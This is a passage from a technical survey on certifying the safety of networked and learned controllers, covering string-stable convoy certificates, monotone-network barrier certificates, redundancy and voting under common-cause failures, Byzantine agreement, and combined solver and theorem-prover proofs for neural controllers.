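For example, suppose car 2 is safe when its deviation is at most r₂, and car 3 when its deviation is at most r₃. With gains of 0.8 and 0.9, car 2 stays safe if car 3's deviation is at most r₂/0.8, and car 3 stays safe if car 2's is at most r₃/0.9. Setting r₂ = r₃ = 1 satisfies both conditions. With gains of 1.2 and 0.9, r₃ would have to be at most 0.83r₂ and at least 0.9r₂, so no choice works. Checking the connections therefore amounts to checking the small-gain condition.

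Capucci and Myers also prove that a certificate for a coarse model carries over to a more detailed system if a map between their states matches the two systems step by step. They contribute the algebra and leave practical tools to later work, so someone still has to find the functions.

### Training string-stable certificates

Finding these functions by hand is difficult because each car's inequality contains its neighbours' functions. Zhou and colleagues train neural networks to represent them, in a loop of four steps:

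1. Fit a neural network to sampled data so that it predicts each vehicle's next state.
2. Train the functions Vᵢ, the coefficients γᵢⱼ and the controllers together, with a penalty wherever an inequality fails. Rescaling the coefficients keeps their sum at 1 − ε.
3. Run a verifier, a program that searches the whole operating region for a state that violates an inequality.
4. If the verifier finds one, add 20 slightly altered copies to the training data and return to step 2.

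Their vehicle platoon took two rounds, a drone formation three and a small power grid six. When the verifier finds no violation, the inequalities hold throughout the region for the fitted model. To extend this result to the real vehicle, Zhou and colleagues add a safety margin that covers the model's largest error on a grid of test points, plus the most that the error could grow between them. This requires a known limit on how sharply the true dynamics can change, and the error must be measured at every grid point. Ten values for each of five quantities make 100,000 points, and adding a neighbour with its own gap and speed would multiply that by 100.

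In simulation, the researchers made the speed swing up and down once every 15 seconds and measured the largest factor by which any vehicle enlarged the swing:

| Controller | Swings of 4 m/s | Swings of 7 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Original learned controller | 1.0011 | 4.6056 |
| Trained with an earlier kind of composed stability certificate | 0.9954 | 1.1157 |
| Trained with string-stability certificates | 0.9931 | 0.9932 |

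The middle row confirms that network stability is not enough, since under the larger swings a disturbance grew by almost 12 per cent between neighbours. The top row shows that testing only with small swings can be misleading. The original controller looked almost acceptable with swings of 4 metres per second, but it enlarged swings of 7 metres per second more than fourfold.

Training and verifying a 50-vehicle platoon from scratch did not finish within four hours. By checking only representative vehicles and reusing their certificates, the researchers finished in about 18 minutes. When they added five vehicles to a verified platoon of five, reuse cut the verification time from 236 seconds to 61. The theorem behind this requires that the original vehicles do not react to the new ones. It therefore covers cars that join at the back but not a car that merges into the middle, because the car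 behind it must then follow the new car.

### Neighbours that come and go

*Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) adds a safety requirement and allows neighbours to change. The agents must reach a goal without entering unsafe states, and each reacts to a limited number of the nearest agents within its sensing radius.

For stability, the rate of change of each Vᵢ must be at most a weighted sum of Vᵢ and its current neighbours' functions. The neighbours' weights are never negative, so losing a neighbour can only tighten this bound. A single matrix containing the weights of every possible neighbour therefore covers all arrangements. If that matrix describes a stable system, some weighted sum of the Vᵢ falls exponentially. This test is conservative because it treats all possible neighbours as present at once.

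For safety, each agent has a function hᵢ that is zero or positive when the agent is safe. The rate of change of hᵢ must be at least a weighted sum of hᵢ and the neighbours' functions, again with no negative weights on the neighbours. Suppose all the functions start positive. When the first reaches zero, the others are still at least zero, so its rate of change cannot be negative and it does not fall further.

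That argument limits how fast hᵢ can change, but it does not rule out a jump. The inputs to hᵢ include the neighbours' states, and these inputs change abruptly when a new agent comes within range. In the convoy, a car that merges in front of car 3 can instantly cut the measured gap from 52 metres to 20.

Zhou, Wu and Yang trained controllers and certificates for a platoon of three followers in about 37 minutes. Training for six followers took two hours, and the runs for 30 and 300 did not finish. They then reused the three-follower result for a platoon of 300 without further training. In simulation, the certified controllers' average time to collision was 2 per cent longer than that of the original controllers, but their error in tracking the desired speed was 12 per cent larger.

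The reuse theorems in both papers require a map that sends each agent of the new system to a different agent of the verified one. No such map exists when the new system is larger, so going from 3 cars to 300 requires a further condition. One sufficient condition is that all followers share one controller and one pair of certificate functions and watch only the car ahead, because every follower then has to satisfy the same inequalities. A convoy of cars from competing firms would not meet this condition.

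Zhou, Wu and Yang leave delays, outside disturbances and real hardware to future work. Delay alone can destabilise a system that was proved stable without it. Suppose a controller removes 80 per cent of its measured error at every step. With fresh readings, an error of 1 falls to 0.2 and then to 0.04. If the readings are two steps old, a delay of only 0.2 seconds at ten steps a second, the controller keeps correcting for an error that has already gone. A steady error of 1 then overshoots to −1.56 and swings back to 2.15, and the swings keep growing.

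### Subsystems without a model

*From Data to Global Asymptotic Stability of Unknown Large-Scale Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Zaker, Nejati and Lavaei, 2025) applies small-gain reasoning to subsystems whose equations are unknown. The method requires one recorded run from each subsystem, whose dynamics must be a combination of known terms, such as powers of the speed, with unknown coefficients.

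A coasting car shows why so little data can be enough. Suppose drag slows it at a rate av + bv², where v is its speed and a and b are unknown. A recording gives decelerations of 0.15 metres per second squared at 10 metres per second and 0.40 at 20. At 30 metres per second, the pair (v, v²) is (30, 900), which equals 3 × (20, 400) − 3 × (10, 100). The deceleration at 30 must therefore be 3 × 0.40 − 3 × 0.15 = 0.75, and calculating it requires neither a measurement at that speed nor the values of a and b. Zaker and colleagues use the same idea for whole subsystems. The recording must be varied enough that weighted sums of its samples can reproduce every combination of the terms.

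For each subsystem, an optimisation program then finds a controller and a Lyapunov function that satisfy

rate of change of Vᵢ ≤ −κᵢVᵢ + ρᵢ|wᵢ|²,

where wᵢ contains the states of the neighbours. A large κᵢ means that the subsystem recovers quickly, and a large ρᵢ means that its neighbours disturb it strongly. If the influences are small enough compared with the rates of recovery, the local functions combine into one for the network, which then returns to its target from any starting state. The work grows in proportion to the number of subsystems, and Zaker and colleagues report results for networks with up to 2,000 states.

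The guarantee holds only if the list of terms is complete. If drag also had a v³ term, the figure of 0.75 would be wrong, and the two measurements would not reveal the error. The method also needs rates of change, which engineers usually have to estimate from recorded states. In the example, errors of 0.01 in the two decelerations could produce an error of 0.06 at 30 metres per second. Finally, Zaker and colleagues assume that the connections between subsystems are known, so the calculation again omits any influence that nobody listed, such as interference between radars.

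### Monotone networks

Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, certify much larger networks by assuming a particular structure. A network is monotone if raising any part of its state, or any input, never lowers any part of the next state. If f gives the next state, this means that

x ≤ y and u ≤ v imply f(x, u) ≤ f(y, v),

where each inequality must hold for every component. In their model of motorway traffic, for instance, extra cars on one segment never reduce the number on another segment a moment later. The unsafe states must also be upper closed, which means that raising any value in an unsafe state leaves it unsafe. Congestion fits this description, since adding cars does not relieve it.

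Under these assumptions a few checks can cover infinitely many states. Divide the state space into boxes. Every state in a box lies between the box's lowest corner, where all the values are smallest, and its highest corner. If the barrier certificate B is monotone too, B after a step from any state in the box is no greater than B after a step from the highest corner, with the inputs also at their highest. The three conditions on a barrier certificate then become checks at corners:

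- B is at most γ at the highest corner of each box of starting states.
- B is at least η at the lowest corner of each box of unsafe states.
- For each box, if B is at most δ at the lowest corner, it is at most δ after a step from the highest corner.

A box in 1,000 dimensions has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ corners, and these checks use only two of them. In principle, restricting the search to monotone functions excludes no safe network of this kind, because Alavi and colleagues prove that every such network has a monotone certificate. Their proof takes all the states the network can reach and adds every state below them. Monotonicity keeps trajectories inside this enlarged set, and an upper-closed unsafe set cannot overlap it. A function that is low inside the set and high outside it is therefore a certificate.

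The traffic benchmark has 1,000 motorway segments. Densities start at 5 or less, cars enter at a rate of at most 7.5, and any density above 40 is unsafe. If every segment has a density of 9.9 and cars enter at the maximum rate, then according to the benchmark's equations each segment passes cars on at a rate of 7.5, the same rate at which it receives them, so the densities stay constant. By monotonicity, traffic that starts out lighter never becomes denser than 9.9, whatever the pattern of arrivals within that limit.

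Alavi and colleagues' program cannot do this calculation because it does not have the equations. It can only run a simulator to get the next state from a given state and input, and it trains a neural network to act as B. When the training loss reaches exactly zero, all the corner checks hold and B is a valid certificate. If training fails, the program can divide the boxes into smaller ones or look further ahead, requiring B to stay low for K steps before concluding that it stays low at the next. On a road with two segments, four boxes were enough with K = 100, while K = 1 required 103,000.

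| Network | States | K | Samples | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillators connected like a 118-node power grid | 118 | 2 | 125 | 10 |
| Oscillators connected like a 13,659-node power grid | 13,659 | 2 | 13,666 | 787 |
| Motorway traffic | 1,000 | 50,000 | 151,001 | 542 |
| Ribosomes moving along a strand of RNA | 1,000 | 5,000 | 16,001 | 14,113 |

Alavi and colleagues tried two rival methods on these networks. One had not converged after 12 hours, and the other, which needs at least 2ⁿ samples for n states, ran out of memory. Alavi and colleagues prove that the number of simulator queries their own method makes grows at most in proportion to n, provided that the number of boxes and the limit on K do not grow with n. All the sample counts they report equal n + 3K + 1. In practice, K may have to grow with n. When they doubled the ribosome model from 500 states to 1,000, they also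 doubled K from 2,500 to 5,000, and the time rose almost fourfold.

The largest benchmark is easier than its size suggests. Each oscillator has a phase angle, which its neighbours pull towards their own, and the task is to keep every angle below π/8 when all start below π/16. Neighbours can only pull the largest angle down, so a controller that did nothing would succeed. The traffic benchmark also has a wide margin, between 9.9 and 40. Both results show that the method can handle very large networks, but not how often training succeeds when the margin is thin. The oscillator network is monotone only while the angles differ by less than a quarter turn and the coupling is weak enough. The simulation enforces the angle limit by clipping every angle to between 0 and π/4. As with any certificate built from simulator queries, the proof applies to a real network only as far as the simulator is accurate.

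The convoy does not have the required structure, because a larger gap makes car 3 go faster, but a higher speed makes its gap smaller. Counting the gap as a negative number doesn't help, because it reverses both effects. Alavi and colleagues point out that engineers can embed any system in a larger monotone one, although they don't do this in any of their benchmarks. Such an embedding typically tracks an upper and a lower bound for each quantity, and the bounds can drift apart even when the real cars settle down.

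## Theory: redundancy, voting and agreement

The methods so far require every component to satisfy its contract or stay within its gain bound, which is hard to guarantee in a large network. Redundancy relaxes this requirement, because a system with several copies of a component can work as long as enough of the copies do.

### Reliable circuits from unreliable gates

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), the mathematician John von Neumann studied circuits built from gates that sometimes give the wrong output. A gate takes a few inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 0 or 1. He assumed that every gate errs with the same probability ε at each step, independently of the others. Errors accumulate, so if a memory circuit has a 1 per cent chance of erring at each step, a stored bit has only a 57 per cent chance of being right after 100 steps.

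His remedy was to compute each value three times and feed the results to a majority gate, which outputs whatever at least two of its inputs show. Let q be the probability that a given copy is wrong, and suppose that the copies fail independently. Exactly two are wrong with probability 3q²(1 − q) and all three with probability q³, so the majority is wrong with probability

3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 3q² − 2q³.

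The majority gate can err too. Its output is wrong if it passes on a wrong majority or reverses a right one, so after the vote

new q = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3q² − 2q³).

A designer can build this arrangement in triplicate, vote on the three results, and repeat. Starting from copies that are wrong 10 per cent of the time, the error changes as follows:

| Rounds of voting | Gates err 1% of the time | Gates err 20% of the time |
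|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 3.7% | 21.7% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 27.2% |
| 3 | 1.1% | 30.9% |
| Many | 1.03% | 50% |

In the right-hand column, the gates add errors faster than voting removes them, and the output ends up wrong half the time. The boundary between the two outcomes is ε = 1/6. Voting still achieves little just below it. If each gate errs 16 per cent of the time, the output error settles at 38 per cent.

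A useful circuit also needs gates that compute something. The inputs to these gates carry different information and can't correct one another, so the errors can add up to ε + 3q. Von Neumann's construction alternates computation with voting, and he proved that it works for ε below 0.0073. It needs too many gates to be practical, because each further step in the longest chain of gates roughly triples the total, and a calculation 160 steps long would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶.

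His second design carries each bit on a bundle of wires. The bundle counts as 1 if at least 93 per cent of the wires carry a 1, and as 0 if at most 7 per cent do. With gates that err 0.5 per cent of the time, an operation on bundles of 1,000 wires fails about 3 per cent of the time, while one on bundles of 10,000 fails less than once in a billion. He estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need a bundle of 14,000 wires in place of each wire to run eight hours between errors.

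Could a cleverer circuit tolerate worse gates? Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, credit Hajek and Weller with the answer for formulas, which are circuits where each gate's output goes to only one other gate. In 1991 Hajek and Weller proved that one sixth is the exact limit for three-input gates. Below it, formulas can compute every logical function with an error probability that stays under some fixed value less than one half. At one sixth or above, no choice of three-input gates achieves this. Evans and Schulman extended the result to gates with any odd number k of inputs, for which the limit is

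1/2 − 2ᵏ⁻² / (k × C),

where C is the number of ways to choose (k − 1)/2 items from k − 1. This gives 1/6 for three inputs and about 0.233 for five. In general circuits, where one output can feed several gates, an earlier bound of theirs rules out reliable computation with three-input gates at error rates above about 0.211.

All these limits depend on gates failing independently. Von Neumann thought it more realistic that malfunctions would depend on one another and on the state of the network, but he adopted the simpler assumption of independence to make progress.

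### Three controllers with a shared weakness

Suppose car 3 carries three controllers and obeys any command that at least two of them give. Assume for now that the voting device never fails. If each controller fails on one occasion in 100, independently of the others, the formula with p = 0.01 gives a system failure probability of

3p² − 2p³ = 0.0003 − 0.000002 = 0.000298.

That is about 34 times better than one controller. (Voting makes matters worse if p is above one half.)

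Now let 10 per cent of each controller's failures come from a cause that disables all three together, such as a bad software update. The shared cause alone defeats the system with probability 0.001. The remaining failures, with a probability of about 0.009 per controller, add only 0.00024. The total is 0.00124, so the shared cause accounts for about four fifths of system failures. Neither extra controllers nor better ones help much if the shared cause remains:

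| Design | Individual causes, per controller | Shared cause | System failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three controllers, nothing shared | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.00030 |
| Three controllers | 0.0090 | 0.0010 | 0.00124 |
| Five controllers, three must agree | 0.0090 | 0.0010 | 0.00101 |
| Three controllers, individual failures cut tenfold | 0.0009 | 0.0010 | 0.00100 |

Engineers call the fraction of failures that are shared the beta factor. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites values between 0.07 and 0.4 reported in a 1981 study of hardware. In that study's example, a two-out-of-three system had to fail less than once in 1,000 demands. If failures were independent, each component could fail 18 times in 1,000 demands, but with realistic shared causes the limit was 5 in 1,000.

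Littlewood also doubts that beta stays constant as components improve, because the work that removes individual faults may miss the shared ones. He found little hard evidence either way. The last row of the table shows such a case, with beta rising from 10 to 53 per cent. Beta was effectively 100 per cent for the software fault that shut down both of Ariane 5's inertial units.

### Why separately written versions fail together

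In N-version design, separate teams develop versions of the same function and the system votes on their outputs. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that programs written by teams who never spoke to each other do not necessarily fail independently, although early advocates of N-version design tended to assume they would.

Imagine all the versions that teams might write, and let θ(x) be the fraction of them that fail on input x. This is the difficulty of x. If two teams work independently, both of their versions fail on x with probability θ(x)². The car meets inputs at random, so the probability of a joint failure is the average of θ², which is always

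(average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is what we would expect if the versions failed independently. The variance is positive unless every input that can occur is equally difficult. When it is positive, even versions from teams that had no contact fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, because one version's failure is evidence that the input was hard, which makes the other more likely to fail too.

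Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, each causing half of all versions to fail, and the rest cause no failures. The average version then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail with probability 0.005² = 0.000025. But two randomly chosen versions both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs on average, so the actual probability is 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, which is 100 times as high. A system that fails only when both versions fail therefore still fails half as often as a single version.

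Two-out-of-three voting does not improve reliability in this case, because on a hard input at least two of three versions fail with probability one half, the same as for one version. If 60 per cent of versions failed on each hard input, voting would raise the failure probability from 0.006 to about 0.0065. Eckhardt and Lee prove that majority voting is on average no worse than a single version if no input makes more than half of the versions fail.

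Even mild variation in difficulty between inputs can greatly increase the number of versions needed to meet a strict reliability target. In one hypothetical population, no version fails on 99 per cent of inputs, between 1 and 10 per cent of versions fail on each of the others, and the average version fails twice in 10,000 runs. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 versions, whereas five would be enough if versions failed independently. In another population, some inputs make most versions fail, and seven versions do better than any larger number.

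The same mathematics applies to identical hardware. Littlewood describes a model by Hughes in which the environment varies instead of the inputs. If every emergency cooling pump fails in one environment in ten and works in the rest, a second pump adds no protection. If each pump has a 10 per cent chance of failing in every environment, a second pump cuts system failures by a factor of ten.

The model explains the dependence but doesn't predict its size for a new system. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that estimating θ(x) would take many independently developed versions. They conclude that two versions that each fail once in 1,000 demands do not justify a claim of one in a million for the pair, so someone has to measure the pair itself. The formula also gives an average over all possible pairs, and a particular pair may do much better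 or worse. In the best-known test of independence, Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program and rejected the assumption.

Learned controllers may be easier to study in this respect. Retraining a network usually costs far less than hiring another team of programmers, so an engineer could train 50 versions and count how many fail on each test input. The counts would estimate how difficult each input is for one training method and one data set, but they would not cover untested inputs.

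### Forcing versions to differ

If two versions have the same hard inputs because their developers work in the same way, a manager can require different methods. Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), extended the model to cover this. Methods A and B each have their own difficulty, θA and θB, and one version from each fails on the same random input with probability

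(average of θA) × (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB.

The covariance is negative when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, so in theory forced diversity can do better than independence.

For example, method A might use cameras and struggle in low sun, while method B uses radar and struggles near metal barriers. Suppose each method has its own set of hard inputs, which makes up 1 per cent of all inputs and defeats half of that method's versions. The result depends on how far the two sets overlap:

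| Inputs that are hard for both methods | Joint failure probability | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (the same set) | 0.0025 | 100 times higher |
| 0.1% | 0.00025 | 10 times higher |
| 0.01% | 0.000025 | Equal |
| None | 0 | No joint failures |

To match independence, the two methods may share only one hard input in 100. Heavy rain that affects both sensors could easily exceed that.

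Because (θA − θB)² is never negative, a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of an AA pair and a BB pair. Mixing can still be the wrong choice if method B is much less reliable than method A, and the inequality does not extend to two-out-of-three voting. Suppose there are three kinds of hard input, each making up 1 per cent of the total. Versions built by method A always fail on the first and second kinds, those built by B on the second and third, and those built by C on the first and third, so each version fails on 2 per cent of inputs. A vote among three A versions also fails on 2 per cent, but a vote among one version of each type fails on 3 per cent, because two of the three versions fail on every kind of hard input.

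Littlewood and colleagues report that Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft, but Boeing decided against it for the 777. Boeing thought diversity would restrict communication between software and system engineers, which is an important defence against errors in the requirements. Versions written to the same wrong requirement would all be wrong, so this objection is serious if Leveson is right that most software-related accidents begin with the requirements.

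### Conflicting messages

A vote works only if everyone counts the same votes. Suppose the cars in the convoy have to decide together whether to brake, and car 1 radios an order to the others. A damaged transmitter might send "brake" to one car and "continue" to another. This is a Byzantine fault, one that shows different symptoms to different observers. The name comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), who imagined generals, some of them traitors, trying to agree on a plan by messenger. In terms of cars, they required two things:

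- All the sound cars that receive the order act on the same order.
- If the sender is sound, they act on the order it sent.

*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) showed that, without signatures, tolerating f faulty participants takes at least 3f + 1 participants in total. Tolerating one faulty processor therefore takes at least four processors, whereas engineers had generally assumed that three were enough.

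To see why three cars are too few, consider what car 2 receives in two situations:

1. Car 1 is sound and sends "brake" to cars 2 and 3. Car 3 is faulty and reports to car 2 that its order was "continue". Car 2 must brake, because the sender is sound.
2. Car 1 is faulty and sends "brake" to car 2 and "continue" to car 3. Car 3 is sound and correctly reports "continue" to car 2.

Car 2 receives the same messages in both situations, so it brakes in the second as well. The same reasoning with the roles exchanged shows that car 3 has to obey the "continue" it received, so two sound cars act on different orders. This is a sketch, and Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments about such algorithms are unusually prone to error. The rigorous proof also covers further rounds of messages.

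With a fourth car, the three receivers can share what they received and each take the majority. If the sender is faulty, all three receivers have the same three reports and reach the same result. If a receiver is faulty, each working receiver still has two correct reports out of three. More generally, 3f cars cannot tolerate f faulty ones. If they could, three computers could each simulate f of the cars and together tolerate one faulty computer, which is impossible.

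Rough agreement needs as many participants as exact agreement. Lamport and colleagues prove this for agreeing on a time of attack to within ten minutes, so cars that only need to choose similar speeds face the same limit. Unforgeable signatures help, because car 3 could no longer misreport car 1's order. A single order can then reach all the sound participants consistently, however many others are faulty. A majority vote on the participants' own readings still needs a sound majority, which means 2f + 1 participants to tolerate f faulty ones.

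The theorem also requires that messages between sound participants arrive intact, that receivers know who sent them, and that a receiver can detect when a message is missing, which in practice requires a known limit on delay. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), proved that without such a limit, every protocol might run for ever without reaching a decision, even with a single faulty process. A receiver can't tell whether a sender has stopped or is just slow. Controllers that act ten times a second have to set a short deadline, and a sound car whose message misses it counts towards the f faulty ones.

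### Agreeing on a wrong action

Neither condition requires the order to be good. Lamport and colleagues also wanted to prevent a few traitors from making the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but they did not try to define a bad plan. They argued that if the generals vote, a few traitors can change the result only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and then neither plan could be called bad. This argument is reasonable if loyal generals usually judge well. But four controllers trained on data with few motorcycles can run exactly as built, exchange consistent messages and agree to accelerate towards a motorcycle.

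In *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, deVadoss and Artzt (2025) apply the theory to AI. They propose running 3f + 1 AI modules in parallel and acting only on outputs that enough of them agree on. They describe the architecture and its overheads, including at least four times the computation, but report no tests. In one example, four of a car's five modules identify an object as a plastic bag and the fifth identifies it as a person, so the car drives on. The paper treats the fifth module as mistaken, but if that module were right, the same rule would make the car hit a pedestrian.

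Braking for a plastic bag is usually far less harmful than hitting a person, so a majority is a poor threshold here. If two of the five votes were enough to brake, two correct detections would stop the car but a single false alarm would not. deVadoss and Artzt discuss adjusting thresholds in this way. They regard waiting for a quorum as the cautious option, but a moving car keeps travelling while it waits.

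Agreement protocols assume that at most f modules are faulty, and learned models strain this assumption more than any other. An engineer can estimate f for crashed computers or broken radios from their failure rates. But a learned module may be right on one input and wrong on the next, and a hard input can make several modules fail at once. If four modules are drawn from the population in which 1 per cent of inputs defeat half of all versions, more than one module is wrong on 0.69 per cent of inputs, compared with about 0.015 per cent if they failed independently. The assumption that at most one is faulty therefore fails more often than a single module, which is wrong on 0.5 per cent of inputs. If the modules vote on whether to brake or continue and three votes decide, at least three choose the wrong action on 0.31 per cent of inputs, and the vote splits evenly on another 0.38 per cent.

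deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge that a shared flaw can void the guarantee. Their remedy is diversity in architecture, training data and hardware, and they cite the Space Shuttle, which had four computers running the same software and a fifth with independently written software as a backup. Diversity reduces shared failures only as far as the modules' hard inputs differ. It also creates a new difficulty, because two sound modules may respond to the same obstacle in different ways, one by braking and the other by steering left. Either action could be safe, yet the vote counts them as a disagreement, and a mixture of the two might hit the obstacle. Grouping outputs into a few broad actions makes votes easier to compare, but it does not settle which of two safe actions the car should take.

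Byzantine agreement is better suited to faults in the computers and radio links around the modules than to errors in the modules themselves. A module that misidentifies a motorcycle normally sends the same wrong output to every recipient, so the extra participants that guard against conflicting messages do not correct the error. They help when a damaged transmitter or compromised computer sends different values to different cars, and engineers have observed faults of this kind in real hardware.

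## Computer-checked proofs for systems with neural controllers

Contracts, gain bounds and voting all depend on some established fact about each controller. When the controller is a neural network, one program can sometimes prove such a fact, and another can check the argument that the whole system is safe given that fact.

### A proof in two parts

An interactive theorem prover, such as Coq, checks each step of a proof that a person writes. It works well for induction and the mathematics of motion, but poorly for trained networks, whose thousands or millions of numbers have no individual meaning. A neural network verifier, or solver, automatically searches for violations of a stated property, but most can handle only fairly simple statements about the network's inputs and outputs.

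Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, give each program the half of the proof that suits it. Let N be the network, S the ordinary software around it, W a model of the physical world, and Φ the property that the whole system must have. Their method needs a property ψ of the network alone such that

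ψ(N) holds, and for every function f, ψ(f) implies Φ(W(S(f))).

The solver proves the first statement and the theorem prover checks the second. In effect, ψ is the network's contract. The second statement covers every function with the property ψ, so an engineer who retrains the network only has to run the solver again.

### A car in a crosswind

Their main example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, in a wind that blows across the road. Let p be the car's distance from the centre line, v its sideways velocity, w the wind speed and s the sensor reading. At each time step:

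- new w = w + shift, where the shift is at most 1 in either direction
- new p = p + v + new w
- new s = new p + error, where the error is at most 0.25 in either direction
- new v = v + N(new s, s).

The car must never leave the road, so p has to stay between −3 and 3. The property ψ is that, whenever the latest reading x and the previous reading y are both between −3.25 and 3.25,

|N(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25.

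An ideal controller would output y − 2x, the sum of −x, which cancels the car's offset, and −(x − y), which cancels its latest drift. If the current reading x is 2 and the previous reading y is 1, the ideal output is −3, and ψ allows anything between −4.25 and −1.75.

To see why this is enough, let q be the car's previous position. Its last movement was p − q, so without any steering the next position would be 2p − q plus the new wind shift. The controller adds y − 2x + r, where r is the amount by which it misses the ideal. Each reading is a true position plus an error, so the positions cancel:

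next p = wind shift − 2 × latest sensor error + previous sensor error + r.

The size of the right-hand side is less than 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 = 3. The car is therefore still on the road and its next reading is again within 3.25, so the same argument applies to the following step. The car starts at the centre with no wind, and the first gust moves it by at most 1, so by induction it stays on the road for ever.

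Automated tools that compute reachable regions step by step usually cover only a bounded period. Daggitt and colleagues put the practical limit at a few hundred steps. The crosswind is especially hard for these tools because it can keep growing. After 100 steps its speed could be anything from −100 to 100, and the car's velocity has a similarly wide range. The induction relies on the two nearly cancelling, and a tool that stored a separate range for each would lose that information.

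The margin for error is small. If the sensor could be wrong by 0.3, the network would have to come within 1.1 of the ideal instead of 1.25. The model also leaves out delay. If readings reach an otherwise ideal controller one step late, a single wind shift of 1 puts the car off the road by the fifth step, even with no sensor error.

### Joining the two halves

A mismatch between the two halves could invalidate the combined proof even if each half is correct. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) call the difficulty of connecting the halves the embedding gap. Their network takes readings rescaled from the range −4 to 4 metres to the range 0 to 1, so 3.25 metres becomes about 0.906. An engineer who writes the property by hand for both programs could easily use metres in one and rescaled numbers in the other.

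Their remedy is Vehicle, a language in which the engineer writes ψ once, in ordinary units. Its compiler translates ψ into a penalty for training the network, a query for the solver and a statement for the theorem prover. In the 2026 work, Daggitt and colleagues connected Vehicle to four theorem provers and proved the crosswind theorem in each. The theorem provers accept the solver's result as an axiom, so a bug in the solver or in Vehicle could still invalidate the proof.

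The crosswind problem is easy. In an earlier paper also called *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022) verified a network with over 20,000 nodes for it, though they acknowledged that a network that large was "complete overkill" for the task. Recent proofs done entirely in Coq had handled networks with 10 or 20 nodes.

### A drug-dosing device

The medical example in the 2026 paper is more realistic. A network chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin from the patient's current drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. A dose D raises the concentration after a time t by

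D × kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) × (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)),

where kₐ and kₑ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug and V is the volume of blood. The effect rises to a peak at t = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ) and then declines.

The property ψ is that the current concentration plus the peak effect of the new dose never exceeds a safe limit. With the rates in one of the paper's examples, 3.5 and 4.5, the peak effect is about 0.32 × D/V, so the network may prescribe at most about 3.1 × V times the gap between the current concentration and the limit.

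The safety proof is an induction over doses. It assumes that the interval between doses is at least as long as a dose takes to peak, so the effect of every earlier dose is already falling when the next arrives. From then on, the total concentration cannot exceed its level at that moment plus the new dose's peak, and ψ keeps this sum below the limit. The researchers trained a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 nodes, verified ψ with the solver, and completed the argument with a proof of about 1,200 lines in the theorem prover Rocq. They believe this is the first proof in a general-purpose theorem prover that a neural controller acting on a continuously changing process is safe for unlimited time.

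The guarantee covers only overdoses. A network that always prescribed nothing would satisfy ψ but leave the patient's infection untreated. The model also assumes the network receives the exact concentration, without the sensor error that the crosswind model allows. The Rocq proof covers a range of absorption and elimination rates, but the solver needs specific values, so someone has to rerun it for a patient with different rates.

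### How a solver covers infinitely many inputs

Most of these networks are built from units that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a tiny network with two such units, which turns a signal x between −1 and 1 into a braking command:

command = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5).

The command rises with x and levels off at 0.5. Suppose a solver has to prove that it never exceeds 0.6.

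The quickest method is to calculate the range of each layer's outputs from the range of its inputs. The first unit's output is between 0 and 1 and the second's is between 0 and 0.5, so the command is at most 1. This bound is too loose because it doesn't account for both units receiving the same x. A better method bounds each unit by a straight line in x. The first unit is at most (x + 1)/2 and the second is at least (x − 0.5)/2. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels x and gives a maximum command of 0.75, which is still too high.

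The solver then splits the problem into cases. If x is negative, both units output 0, so the command is 0. If x is 0 or more, the first unit outputs x and the second outputs at least x − 0.5, so the command is at most 0.5. Both cases meet the limit, which completes the proof.

Specialists call this combination linear bound propagation with branch and bound. Splitting on n undecided units can produce 2ⁿ cases, so success depends on bounds that settle most cases early. This count applies to one method, and faster ones may exist. A solver that computes bounds without splitting is quicker but leaves more properties undecided.

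### From 2017 to the latest competition

In 2017 an early solver, Reluplex, verified properties of ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. According to the 2022 account by Daggitt and colleagues, the networks receive inputs such as the aircraft's speed and the distance and angle to an intruder, and score five possible actions. The properties concerned the network's choice in a given situation, not the aircraft's behavior over a series of choices, so they correspond to ψ without the second half of the proof.

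Researchers now compare solvers in an annual competition. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and the 2026 competition ranked 13 tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). In the 2026 main track, the winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to another 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, proved or disproved 3,108 properties in total, only 56 fewer than the winner.

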